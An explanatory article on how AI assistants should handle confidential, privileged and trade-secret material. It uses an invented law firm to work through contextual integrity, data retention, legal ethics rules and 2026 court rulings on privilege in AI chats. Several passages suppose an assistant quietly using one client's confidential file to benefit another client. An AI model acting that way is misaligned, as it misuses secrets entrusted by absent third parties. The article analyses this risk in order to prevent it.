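# How an AI assistant should handle confidential and privileged material

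## Confidentiality, privilege and how an assistant comes to hold secrets

AI assistants use large language models to answer questions, draft documents and, increasingly, act for people by reading mail, opening files and sending messages. An assistant that acts through tools in this way is called an agent. This work requires access to documents that often contain things people shared in confidence, such as a diagnosis, a password, a draft contract or a lawyer's advice. Handling such material well means using it for the task without letting it reach anyone who should not have it. Doctors and lawyers have long had similar duties. Companies that build assistants are still working out which of those duties apply to assistants and how to make a model follow them.

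An invented law firm has two clients, Arden and Birch. Arden makes paint. Its resin supplier, Corbin, is suing it over unpaid invoices, and Arden's defence is that the resin was bad. Birch builds boats and hired the firm to negotiate a lease. During that work, Birch's owner told the firm that Corbin's resin had failed on two hulls and that Birch means to change suppliers before Corbin finds out. The firm's AI assistant can search its mail and files, including both clients' folders. A partner asks the assistant to write to Corbin's lawyer and propose a later date for questioning Arden's warehouse supervisor, who is having chemotherapy until June.

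Ordinary products already allow this. OpenAI's *Release notes* for October 2026 announced that ChatGPT users could connect their iCloud mail and calendar. A month earlier, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* announced access to files from Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, along with a tool that queries business data using the connected account's existing permissions. An assistant connected this way can open whatever the partner can, including both folders. The letter needs one sentence about dates, but the assistant can also read the supervisor's diagnosis, Arden's paint recipe, Arden's doubts about its own case, and Birch's complaint, which would help Arden a good deal.

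### Private, confidential, privileged, secret

In everyday speech these words are close to synonyms. In the firm's files they pick out different facts.

Privacy concerns people and how information about them travels. The supervisor's chemotherapy is private. So is a sister's email telling the partner that a neighbour has left her husband. The firm's duty to its clients does not cover that gossip, because it did not come from a client and has no bearing on a case.

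Confidentiality is a duty not to reveal or misuse information received in trust, whoever asks for it. For lawyers the duty is very wide. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, that state's version of a national model, it covers "all information relating to the representation, whatever its source". Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* explains that the American Bar Association's model rule covers even facts in the public record. Suppose a court found in 2019 that Arden had paid another supplier late. Although the judgment is public and sharing it would invade nobody's privacy, the firm may not volunteer it to Corbin's lawyer without Arden's consent. Minnesota's rule is looser, and lets a lawyer reveal unprivileged information if the client has not asked for it to be kept confidential and the lawyer reasonably believes that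 disclosure would neither embarrass the client nor be likely to harm it. In a suit about unpaid invoices, a finding of late payment would be very unlikely to meet that test.

Privilege is a legal right to keep certain communications, such as those between lawyer and client, out of evidence. *§ 38.02 Professional Responsibility Distinguished* explains that privilege is narrower than the ethical duty of confidentiality because it protects only communications and applies only in legal proceedings. Arden's director wrote to the partner that the drums of resin had stood in an unheated shed all winter, and asked whether this weakened the defence. Corbin generally cannot force anyone to hand over that message. But the fact that the drums stood in the shed is not privileged, so Corbin's lawyer may question the supervisor about it under oath. The partner's memo ranking the weak points of the defence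 is work product, which is material that a lawyer or client prepares for litigation. US law partly shields it from the other side. Courts have begun to rule on whether privilege survives once such papers pass through an AI assistant.

Trade secrecy protects business information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. Arden's paint recipe is a trade secret. It is not private information, because it is not about a person, and giving a copy to Arden's lawyer does not make it privileged. The recipe would stop being a trade secret if it became common knowledge in the trade, whereas the firm owes Arden confidentiality about the 2019 judgment even though anyone can read it.

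A safeguard tuned to one of these categories will therefore miss the others. A filter for personal data would catch the chemotherapy but let through the recipe and Birch's plan to leave Corbin.

### Contextual integrity

None of the four labels determines who may hear a fact. When people call something secret, they usually mean that it is secret from certain others, a point that *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) takes from the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. Her theory of contextual integrity is now the usual framework for research on what language models should disclose. According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to the legitimate norms of the setting, such as medicine, education or friendship. A full description of a flow has five parameters: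 the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information moves. Such conditions include consent, "in confidence", "with notice", "required by law" and "for sale".

In the partner's letter, the firm (sender) tells Corbin's lawyer (recipient) that the supervisor (subject) cannot attend before June (type: her availability), and she has agreed that the firm may pass this on (condition). That flow is proper. Changing any one parameter can spoil it:

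- Recipient: the firm sends the same sentence to a company where the supervisor has applied for a job.
- Type of information: the letter gives her diagnosis. Corbin's lawyer needs a date and has no use for the illness.
- Subject: the sentence is about Birch's production manager, and Corbin learns that Birch has dealings with the firm.
- Sender: the hospital writes instead, and its letterhead alone reveals that she is a patient.
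- Condition: she mentioned June on the understanding that nobody outside the firm would hear of it. The same words to the same lawyer now break a promise.

Nissenbaum insists that all five parameters need values, because people will fill in a missing one differently. She also rejects the idea that privacy means stopping the flow of information. An assistant that refuses to write the letter, or leaves out June to be safe, fails at its task without protecting anyone. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), a design for controlling which documents a model can retrieve, accordingly treats both wrongful blocking and wrongful disclosure as violations of the norm.

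Nissenbaum states the theory for personal information, so it does not cover everything in the firm's files. Arden's recipe strictly falls outside it, although the five parameters can still describe how a recipe moves. The theory also needs a norm to start from. Nissenbaum begins with a presumption in favour of established norms, then tests them against the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since the powerful often decide which practices become established. A more mundane difficulty for a working assistant is that existing rules may not settle a particular case. Thornton and colleagues observe that the US health privacy law HIPAA may restrict who sees a clinical record without settling which nurse in a clinic may open a particular patient's record. They conclude that an accountable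 person or body has to decide. Somebody at the law firm must likewise decide whether work for Arden may draw on Birch's folder at all.

Information can also do harm without being disclosed. Suppose the assistant reads Birch's complaint and then, without mentioning Birch, adds to the letter some pointed questions about how Corbin's resin behaves on boats. The firm has used one client's confidence to benefit another, even though no sentence from Birch's file has left the firm. The duty of confidentiality covers this because it forbids misuse as well as disclosure, but the five parameters alone do not. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who helped to formalise the theory, has urged adding a sixth parameter for how information is used, and Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded.

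### The parties, and the person who is absent

Three parties can give an assistant instructions. The provider trains and serves the model. The operator builds a product on it and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user usually cannot see. The user makes the requests. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, calls these three the model's principals, the parties on whose behalf it acts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, calls the operator the "developer" and ranks OpenAI's rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. In the invented case, the firm built its own assistant, so the firm is the operator and the partner is the user. If the firm had bought a finished product from a legal software company, that company would be the operator.

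Everyone else is a third party, including Arden and Birch. They are the lawyer's clients, but the assistant does not act for them as it does for the partner. What they told the firm is therefore a third-party secret, meaning confidential information about someone who is neither the user nor the operator and has not agreed to let the assistant have it. Such secrets tend to reach the assistant through several people. The supervisor told Arden's personnel manager about her treatment, the manager told the director, and the director wrote to the partner, whose mailbox the assistant can search. Each had a good reason to pass the information on, but nobody asked the supervisor whether a language model might read it, and the assistant cannot ask her now.

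The format of a conversation makes the absence worse. Under the *Model Spec*, every message has a role that determines how much authority its instructions have, but there is no role for a third party. Birch's words reach the model inside a file or a tool's output, and OpenAI gives instructions in such content no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If Birch's owner headed the email "do not let this leave the firm", the assistant would not have to obey the line as a command, but a well-trained model should treat it as good evidence of what Birch expects. The effective protection has to come from the provider's training, the operator's standing instructions or the user's request. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to help the people it works with or on behalf of, "as well as" society, which allows Claude to consider Birch's interests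 but does not allow Birch to instruct it.

Sometimes a secret must be kept from the person it is about. Mireshghallah and colleagues wrote meeting transcripts in which three coworkers discuss a fourth's poor health or plan a surprise party for them. The fourth then joins the meeting, and the assistant has to write a summary for everyone. An assistant may also not know who the recipient is. OpenAI notes that in products other companies build on its models, the assistant cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what that user sees.

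### Where a secret can sit

A secret can influence a reply only if it is in the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its context window (all the text the model can read while it writes). Copies of the secret may also exist in other systems that the model never accesses.

| Place | Who puts the secret there | How long it lasts | Can the model withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator | Until the operator changes it | Yes |
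| User message | The user | As long as the chat, though long chats lose their older parts from view | Yes |
| Attached file | The user, or an operator who builds it into the product | The passage lasts as long as the chat, the saved file often longer | Yes, in what it writes |
| Retrieved document | Whoever filed it; a search program selects it | The passage lasts as long as the chat, the original as long as its owner keeps it | Yes, in what it writes |
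| Tool result | An outside program that the model called | As long as the chat; the outside service may keep its own copy | Yes, in what it writes |
| Persistent memory (stored notes about a user) | The product, drawing on earlier chats and other sources | Until someone deletes it | Yes, when the note returns to the context window |
| Provider's logs | The provider's servers, automatically | Often up to 30 days, sometimes years | No |
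| Model weights | The provider, through training | As long as anyone keeps the model | Only in part |

For the first six rows, withholding means leaving out of the output something the model has already read. According to the *Model Spec*, the model writes a request to a tool, the software appends the tool's answer to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model can therefore judge that the letter doesn't need Birch's email only after the email is in the context window. From then on, its discretion depends on learned behaviour, which can fail, and researchers have measured how often. Thornton and colleagues prefer to withhold records before they reach the model, reasoning that a model cannot disclose a record it never received.

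An assistant's output includes not only its visible reply but also its search queries, which someone else receives. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that remembered details, such as a user's dietary preferences, may shape the queries ChatGPT sends.

Deleting a secret takes more work than sharing it. A file saved in ChatGPT survives the deletion of the chat that used it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If the firm disconnected Birch's mail from the assistant, old conversations would keep whatever they had already drawn from it, because disconnecting stops only future access. Memory adds another copy, since it can draw on past chats, saved files and connected accounts such as Gmail, and a saved memory outlives the chat it came from. A user can select "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI warns that this leaves the source in place. Project-only memory is a stronger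 measure. It stops chats inside a project from referring to chats outside it, or the other way round, so the firm could use it to keep Arden's work apart from Birch's.

The model has no control over what the provider logs. If the partner's request mentions chemotherapy, the provider may store the word even if the letter omits it. OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' traffic for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, and longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Eligible customers can arrange for zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or replies after processing. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain conversation content from its programming interface by default, but it requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It may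 also keep content flagged by its automated safety systems for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement.

Secrets enter the weights when a provider trains on text that contains them. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data that business customers send through its API unless they opt in. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the relevant setting is on. A partner who pastes the director's message about the shed into a personal account may therefore expose it to training, whereas the firm's own product would only have logged it. Deleting the chat afterwards does not undo any training already done on it. A model can decline to repeat what it learned, but it has no index of its training text, and nothing in the weights marks the director's message as confidential.

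## What professional duties would require of an assistant

No bar or medical board licenses AI models, so no professional code binds them directly. But a lawyer or doctor who uses an assistant must still follow a code, and can do so only if the assistant behaves in certain ways. The professions' rules can therefore serve as a specification for the assistant, once someone translates each rule into behavior that a tester can observe.

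### The rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with changes. ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a training pack for company lawyers, reprints the rules with the official comments.

Rule 1.6(a) forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or an exception applies. Implied permission covers the partner's letter about dates, since a client who wants a lawsuit defended expects the lawyer to arrange the questioning of witnesses. The comments extend the ban to statements that don't reveal the secret themselves but could reasonably lead someone else to discover it. So if the town has only one boatbuilder, an assistant that replaces "Birch" with "a local boatbuilder" breaks the rule.

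Rule 1.6(c) separately requires reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure and unauthorised access. Whether efforts are reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is without more protection, what that protection costs, and how much it hinders the work. A firm that made reasonable efforts does not violate Rule 1.6(c) even if a leak occurs.

Under Rule 1.8(b), as published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer may not use a client's information "to the disadvantage of the client" without informed consent. Rule 1.9 extends the limits on use and disclosure past the end of the case. Bloomberg Law explains that the ban on disclosure lasts forever, but a lawyer may use information against a former client once it is generally known.

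Rule 1.10 treats a firm as one lawyer, so one member's conflict of interest usually disqualifies everyone at the firm. If a lawyer brings the conflict from a previous firm, the new firm can screen that lawyer, which means excluding them from the matter and its fees and notifying the former client in writing. Under a comment to Rule 1.9, when a lawyer has general access to all of a firm's files and regularly joins discussions of its clients' affairs, others should infer that the lawyer knows everything about all of those clients. People could draw the same inference about an assistant connected to the firm's whole document store.

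Rule 1.18 protects people who consult a lawyer about hiring one, even if they never do. Suppose a former employee of Arden tells the chatbot on the firm's website that she wants to sue Arden, and describes the weak points of her claim. The firm may not use or reveal what she wrote, and may be barred from defending Arden against her. Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) advises firms to enter such people promptly in their conflict-checking systems. A better chatbot would ask for the names of everyone involved, and check them, before asking about her claim. It would also hinder people who consult a firm only to disqualify it from helping their opponent, which Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-207* (2026) calls taint-shopping.

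Rule 4.4(b) covers documents sent by mistake. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to ensure that nonlawyers who assist them, including outside services, act compatibly with the lawyers' own duties.

### Medical records and English solicitors

HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard covers reading records as well as sharing them. It requires a US clinic to make reasonable efforts to limit the health information it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose requires. A clinic's assistant that opens ten years of psychiatric notes to prepare a bill for a broken wrist has failed to meet this standard, even if the bill is correct. The standard does not apply when one clinician sends records to another for treatment, because a missing detail could hurt the patient. Lawyers' rules are looser about access within a firm, where colleagues may share client information unless the client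 has asked them to confine it to particular lawyers.

HIPAA also regulates outside processors, which it calls business associates. A clinic may give them records only under a contract that limits their use of the data, requires safeguards and breach reports, and binds their subcontractors. When the contract ends, the processor must return or destroy the records if feasible, and otherwise keep protecting them. All these duties depend on who holds the information. Arden's law firm learned about the supervisor's chemotherapy from her employer, so HIPAA does not bind the firm, although Rule 1.6 does.

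The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code requires English solicitors to keep every client's affairs confidential and, with a few exceptions, to tell each client everything they know that is material to that client's case. If these duties conflict, confidentiality takes priority, and the solicitor may have to stop acting. In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), an accountancy firm had helped a prince with litigation and then, for another client, began investigating matters that concerned him, behind an information barrier set up for the purpose. The House of Lords stopped the work, holding that the firm had to keep the prince's information confidential, not merely take reasonable steps to do so. By that standard, a firm that chose an assistant carefully would not be excused if the assistant leaked confidential information.

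| Duty | Behaviour to check | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (Rule 1.6(a)) | Outgoing text holds only what the task needs, and a stranger could not identify the client from it | The details are harmless singly but identify the client together |
| Reasonable safeguards (Rule 1.6(c)) | The assistant asks before sending client material to a new recipient or service | A web search whose wording gives away the case |
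| No harmful use (Rule 1.8(b)) | Drafts for one client come out alike with and without another client's folder | The secret affects only which questions the assistant thinks to ask |
| Former clients and screens (Rules 1.9 and 1.10) | A screened lawyer's searches return nothing from the closed file | An old summary survives in persistent memory |
| Would-be clients (Rule 1.18) | The chatbot collects names before facts | The visitor types the whole story at once |
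| Papers sent by mistake (Rule 4.4(b)) | The assistant stops, withholds the contents and alerts the lawyer | A whistleblower sent the paper on purpose |
| Supervision (Rule 5.3) | The assistant shows the lawyer which files it opened | The lawyer may not see one of those files |
| Minimum necessary (HIPAA) | The assistant opens only the parts of a record that the task needs | A vague request, such as "check her history" |
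| Contracts with processors (HIPAA) | Records go only to services under contract | A contracted service passes them to another company's model |
| Secrecy and candour together (England) | The assistant refers a clash to someone who may see both files | The referral itself hints at a secret |

### When the client must agree first

ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the Model Rules to generative AI. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into a self-learning tool, because the tool could later reproduce that information for someone else. The lawyer must explain why the tool would help, what information will go into it and how others might use that information against the client. A stock sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The risk exists even if only one firm uses the tool, because it could reproduce information from Birch's file for a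 colleague working for Arden, who might use it without realising where it came from.

Whether a lawyer needs consent depends on what the tool does with the information. A lawyer who asks for general ideas without entering anything about a client needs no consent. According to an article in JOLT Digest, Opinion 512 is the next step after earlier guidance on cloud storage, which let lawyers use outside technology if they took reasonable care in choosing and using it.

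Most later opinions take the same approach. NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) describes Oregon's general opinion as breaking no new ground, and the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* finds no new duties either. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) adds that a vendor's promise of confidentiality is not enough. The lawyer has to check whether the terms let the vendor use the data for anything else, and especially sensitive cases may still require the client's consent. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, saying that a lawyer needs informed consent before entering confidential information into any tool that may pose a material risk to confidentiality or security. That would include a tool that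 is never trained on its users' data but stores their files insecurely.

Agents were the main new subject in 2026. The State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* reports that the state's Supreme Court asked the bar in August 2025 to consider them. The resulting guidance tells lawyers to limit which files an agent can reach, and warns that a badly configured agent may carry information from one case into another. Lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that Alabama's opinion also covers agents.

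The Oregon State Bar describes an AI agent whose goal is to sign up a new client. The agent might send an engagement letter without consulting anyone, and the recipient could reasonably conclude that they now have a lawyer. In Oregon, a client's reasonable belief determines whether an attorney-client relationship exists. The bar therefore thinks it prudent to require a lawyer's approval before a chatbot acts on its own. It also wants firms to keep each client's information separate and to find out whose software a vendor's product relies on.

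These opinions do not address leaks that a human reviewer cannot recognise. A partner reading the letter to Corbin's lawyer would notice the word "chemotherapy", but a partner who has never seen Birch's file could not recognise a hint drawn from it. The better the firm separates its clients' information, the fewer such hints each reviewer can recognise. Review works best for secrets the reviewer already knows, so limits on access have to protect the rest.

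### A privileged email in the wrong folder

Corbin's lawyer sends the firm 400 delivery records, as the lawsuit requires. The partner uploads the folder and asks the assistant for a table of deliveries by date. File 212 is an email, included by mistake, in which Corbin's lawyer tells the sales director that one batch was badly mixed and that Corbin should settle.

Under Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who knows or reasonably should know that a document was sent by mistake must promptly notify the sender, but the rule requires nothing else. The law firm BCLP (2010) notes that under earlier ethics opinions, the recipient also had to stop reading and follow the sender's instructions. Some jurisdictions still require more than notice. The State Bar of California's *Rule 4.4 Duties Concerning Inadvertently Transmitted Writings* lets a lawyer read only far enough to establish that the document is privileged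 or work product. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 4.4*, a lawyer who learns of the mistake before reading the document must not read it, and must return or destroy it as the sender directs.

The assistant will probably read file 212 before any human does. It should leave the contents out of the table, run no searches based on them and save nothing to persistent memory. It should tell the partner that the file looks like an email between Corbin and its lawyer, and give the date and the names but not the substance. If the warning mentioned a badly mixed batch, the partner would learn what the email said without opening it. The assistant may draft the notice to Corbin's lawyer, but the partner should decide whether to send it.

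A careful human can stop reading at the letterhead, but a model often receives a whole document at once, so the advice to settle may be in the context window before the model can recognise it as privileged. To meet California's standard, the operator could have software check senders, recipients and subject lines first, and hold back anything that involves the other side's lawyer. The partner should also start a new conversation before asking what settlement to propose, because in the old one nobody could be sure that file 212 had not influenced the assistant's figure.

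This caution has a downside for Arden. Where the Model Rule applies unchanged and no other law intervenes, the partner may be free to read and use the email, and an assistant that always refused to discuss it would be making the lawyer's decision. Still, a pause takes only a few minutes, while reading the email can't be undone and might lead a court to remove the firm from the case. The sensible default is to stop and resume only if the partner has checked the local rules and says to continue.

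The assistant also can't always tell how a document reached the folder. Hinshaw's *ABA Provides Guidance for Ethical and Legal Duties* (2011) discusses ABA Formal Opinion 11-460, which concerns an employer's lawyers who obtain an employee's emails to her own lawyer from her work computer. Nobody sent those emails to the employer by mistake. The Model Rules impose no independent duty to report finding them, though other law may. If Arden uploaded the supervisor's mailbox and it contained messages to her lawyer, the assistant should tell the partner where they came from and let the partner work out which rule applies.

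### One client's secret, another client's case

The firm must not tell Arden about Birch's complaint about the resin, even though it would help Arden, because Arden has no more right to Birch's file than any other outsider. The partner, as a member of the firm, is allowed to know about the complaint unless Birch has restricted the information to particular lawyers or the firm has screened the partner. So the assistant does not necessarily breach a duty by reading Birch's folder, but what it may do with the information is a harder question.

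The American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* gives two examples. A lawyer who learns that a client plans to buy several parcels of land may not buy one of them or recommend that another client buy one. But a lawyer who, while representing one client, learns how a government agency interprets trade legislation may use that knowledge for other clients, because doing so does not harm the first. Birch's secret is more like the plan to buy land, because using it could harm Birch. If Corbin traced a question about boat hulls to Birch, Corbin might cut off deliveries before Birch had a new supplier. If Birch's file had contained only a published method for testing resin, the assistant could have suggested the method to Arden.

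Some questions are proper whatever the assistant has read. Any competent lawyer in a dispute over faulty goods would ask Corbin for complaints from other customers. But a question specifically about boats might reveal what the assistant read in Birch's folder. The firm can check by giving the assistant the same drafting task many times with the folder connected and many times without it. If boats appear only when the folder is connected, the assistant is using Birch's secret. Comparing one draft of each kind would show little, because a model's output varies.

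Even if the firm keeps Birch's information confidential, it still has duties to Arden. Under Model Rule 1.7, a firm has a conflict of interest if there is a significant risk that its duties to one client will materially limit its work for another. Knowing about useful evidence that it isn't allowed to mention could create such a risk. The firm could ask Birch for permission to disclose the evidence, if Arden lets it say enough about the lawsuit to make the request. If Birch refuses and the limitation is serious, the firm may be unable to tell Arden enough about the problem to get valid consent, and would then have to withdraw.

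The assistant should not resolve this by itself, but explaining it to the wrong partner could disclose the secret. The ABA's comments mention firms where junior lawyers can refer ethical problems confidentially to a designated senior partner. An assistant could have the same channel. It could report the possible conflict there and finish the letter about dates without using Birch's information. Closing Birch's folder during work for Arden would be safer still. A separate conflicts check could then use the names of clients and opponents and a line about each case, roughly what the Model Rules let two firms exchange when a lawyer moves between them.

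### Where the analogy strains

Like a secretary, an AI assistant has no licence to lose. The comments to Rule 5.3 tell lawyers to take into account, when supervising such helpers, that they are not subject to professional discipline. But a secretary, unlike an AI assistant, can lose a job or a reputation. A secretary's indiscretion also affects only one office, while a flaw in a widely used model can recur in every firm that uses it. Any penalty has to fall on the provider and the operator, because they can change the model or what it can access.

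Duties to return or destroy papers also fit an assistant poorly. The provider's logs may still hold file 212, so the assistant should never assure Corbin's lawyer that every copy is gone. HIPAA's contracts are more realistic because they put the duty on the company that holds the copies and require it to keep protecting any it can't feasibly destroy.

The most awkward difference is that Corbin's lawyer may be using the same model. If Rule 1.10 treated every copy of a model as one lawyer, no provider could serve both sides of a lawsuit. But the copies share only weights, not context windows, so a copy that has never had access to Arden's files has no more information about Arden's doubts than a law library used by both firms. This holds only as long as nothing carries information between the two sides, such as shared memory or training on either firm's conversations. An assistant can even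 do better than a lawyer here, because it can begin a new conversation without a former client's secret, which a lawyer cannot forget.

### Who owes the duty

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that the law should impose duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on some online companies that hold people's data. He compared these companies to doctors and lawyers because they invite trust, and people depend on them and give them sensitive information without being able to see what they do with it. Their duties would be lighter than a doctor's. They could still make money from the data, but could not use it to betray or manipulate the people who supplied it. US states can punish a lawyer for revealing a client's secrets without violating free speech, and Balkin argued that similar reasoning could support privacy rules for data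 companies.

Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. A doctor's living, by contrast, does not normally depend on working against patients. They argued that if the law really put users first, some companies would have to abandon their business models, and if it left those models alone, the duty of loyalty would mean little. They also feared that the proposal would distract from limiting the companies' market power. Balkin later answered that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so legislators could give users priority.

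That answer deals with the conflict between duties better than with the vagueness of loyalty. For assistants, the professional rules can partly define loyalty, since a court could ask whether a provider's product carried one customer's secret to another. The conflict of interest also depends on how the provider makes money. A provider funded by subscriptions has less reason to exploit conversations than one that sells advertising, although both may want them for training. But Balkin's duties arise from a company's relationship with its users, so they would give little protection to the supervisor or to Birch's owner, who never chose the provider.

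Bar associations leave professional duties with the supervising lawyer. The Washington State Bar Association states that competence and confidentiality remain the lawyer's responsibility, not the manufacturer's or the service provider's. Oregon bases the duty to supervise AI on Rule 5.3, the rule about nonlawyer helpers, while the State Bar of California derives the duty to supervise "technological agents" from the lawyer's own duty of competence. California's approach fits software better because it doesn't require treating a program as a person.

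This view gives an injured client someone to hold responsible and stops a lawyer from blaming the software. It does less to prevent harm, because the partner cannot inspect the provider's servers or retrain the model. The law can place responsibility on both sides, as HIPAA does by holding the clinic responsible and making the processor directly liable too. Outside the professions, there may be no supervisor. When someone pastes a friend's diagnosis into a personal account to ask what it means, no lawyer or clinic is responsible for what happens next, and the friend depends on the provider's policies and how it trained the model.

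## Whether privilege survives the use of an assistant

Suppose Arden's director does not understand the partner's memo ranking the weak points of the defence. The director pastes it into a personal chatbot account, adds that the drums of resin stood in an unheated shed all winter, and asks how bad that is. If Corbin's lawyer later demands the conversation, Arden may have to hand it over, depending on which legal protection it claims and which court hears the dispute. American judges began deciding such cases in 2026 and have not agreed.

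### Two protections with different rules

Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that are made to get or give legal advice and that both intend to keep, and do keep, confidential. A client who shows the communication to an outsider usually loses the privilege, which lawyers call waiver.

In federal civil cases, work-product protection covers papers prepared for litigation, including those a party prepares without a lawyer. An opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, though courts protect a lawyer's opinions more strongly. Work-product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege, so showing the papers to a friend doesn't waive it unless that makes them much more likely to reach the other side.

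### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law. His lawyers had not asked him to use Claude, but he typed in some things they had told him and later gave them the results. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge had ruled.

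On 10 February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan decided that neither protection applied. He gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). The ruling let prosecutors read papers they already held, so nobody had to demand anything from Anthropic.

Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's replies, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, even without a subpoena. The purpose of the exchanges was harder to decide, since Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Rakoff answered that, because the lawyers had not directed him to use it, the question was whether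 Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, and Claude disclaims giving any. Prosecutors had checked this by asking Claude, which replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

The work-product claim failed because Rakoff reads that doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time he wrote them.

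A footnote in the opinion has the widest consequences. Rakoff wrote there that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. By that reasoning, Arden's director has put at risk any privilege in the partner's original advice as well as in the evening's conversation.

Rakoff did consider what a lawyer's direction might have changed. If the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have resembled a professional acting as the lawyer's agent. The idea comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended privilege to an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists this among the questions the decision left open, along with the effect of a non-public tool or a different privacy policy. The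 likely answers differ for each of Rakoff's grounds:

| Rakoff's ground | If a business contract barred training and disclosure | If a lawyer directed the use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude is not a lawyer | No change | Claude might count as the lawyer's agent |
| The policy left no reasonable expectation of confidentiality | Probably falls away | No change on a consumer account |
| Heppner was not seeking a lawyer's advice | No change | Probably falls away |
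| No lawyer asked for the documents (work product) | No change | Falls away |
| Sharing waived privilege in the lawyers' own advice | Weaker, since the provider resembles an email host | Weaker, if Claude counts as an agent |

A better contract alone would therefore not have protected the 31 documents. It would matter more to Arden's director, who has existing advice to keep privileged.

Confidentiality is the ground most open to attack. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*, Kelly, Pencook and colleagues (2026) cite the observation in a *Harvard Law Review* commentary that courts do not ask whether using Gmail to reach a lawyer defeats privilege. They still agree with Rakoff that a service whose vendor can store and reuse what people type differs from a word processor. If so, confidentiality should depend on the vendor's terms rather than the mere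 presence of a vendor.

No higher court has reviewed the ruling yet. Kelly (2026) reported in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that a jury convicted Heppner in May, that the court postponed his October sentencing without setting a new date, and that he reportedly plans to appeal.

### The rulings that protected AI chats

On the day of Rakoff's bench ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used tools such as ChatGPT to prepare her case, and Patti denied the defendants' request for the records. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that if uploading waived protection, hardly any modern way of drafting would be safe. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions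 as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's ruling by arguing that AI is more like a person than a tool. But McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not rule on attorney-client privilege, so *Warner* does not support a claim of that privilege by someone who has shown a lawyer's advice to a chatbot.

Later civil rulings have mostly followed *Warner*. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado in March, a magistrate judge held that the federal civil rule protects a self-represented litigant's AI use, and that sending information through another company's system "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy", as Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* reports. The judge still made the plaintiff say which tool he used. Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* points out that nobody in *Morgan* directly asked for the prompts, which makes the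 decision weaker support than it first appears. *Tym v. Cerno* adopted *Morgan*'s reasoning "at this time and for this case only".

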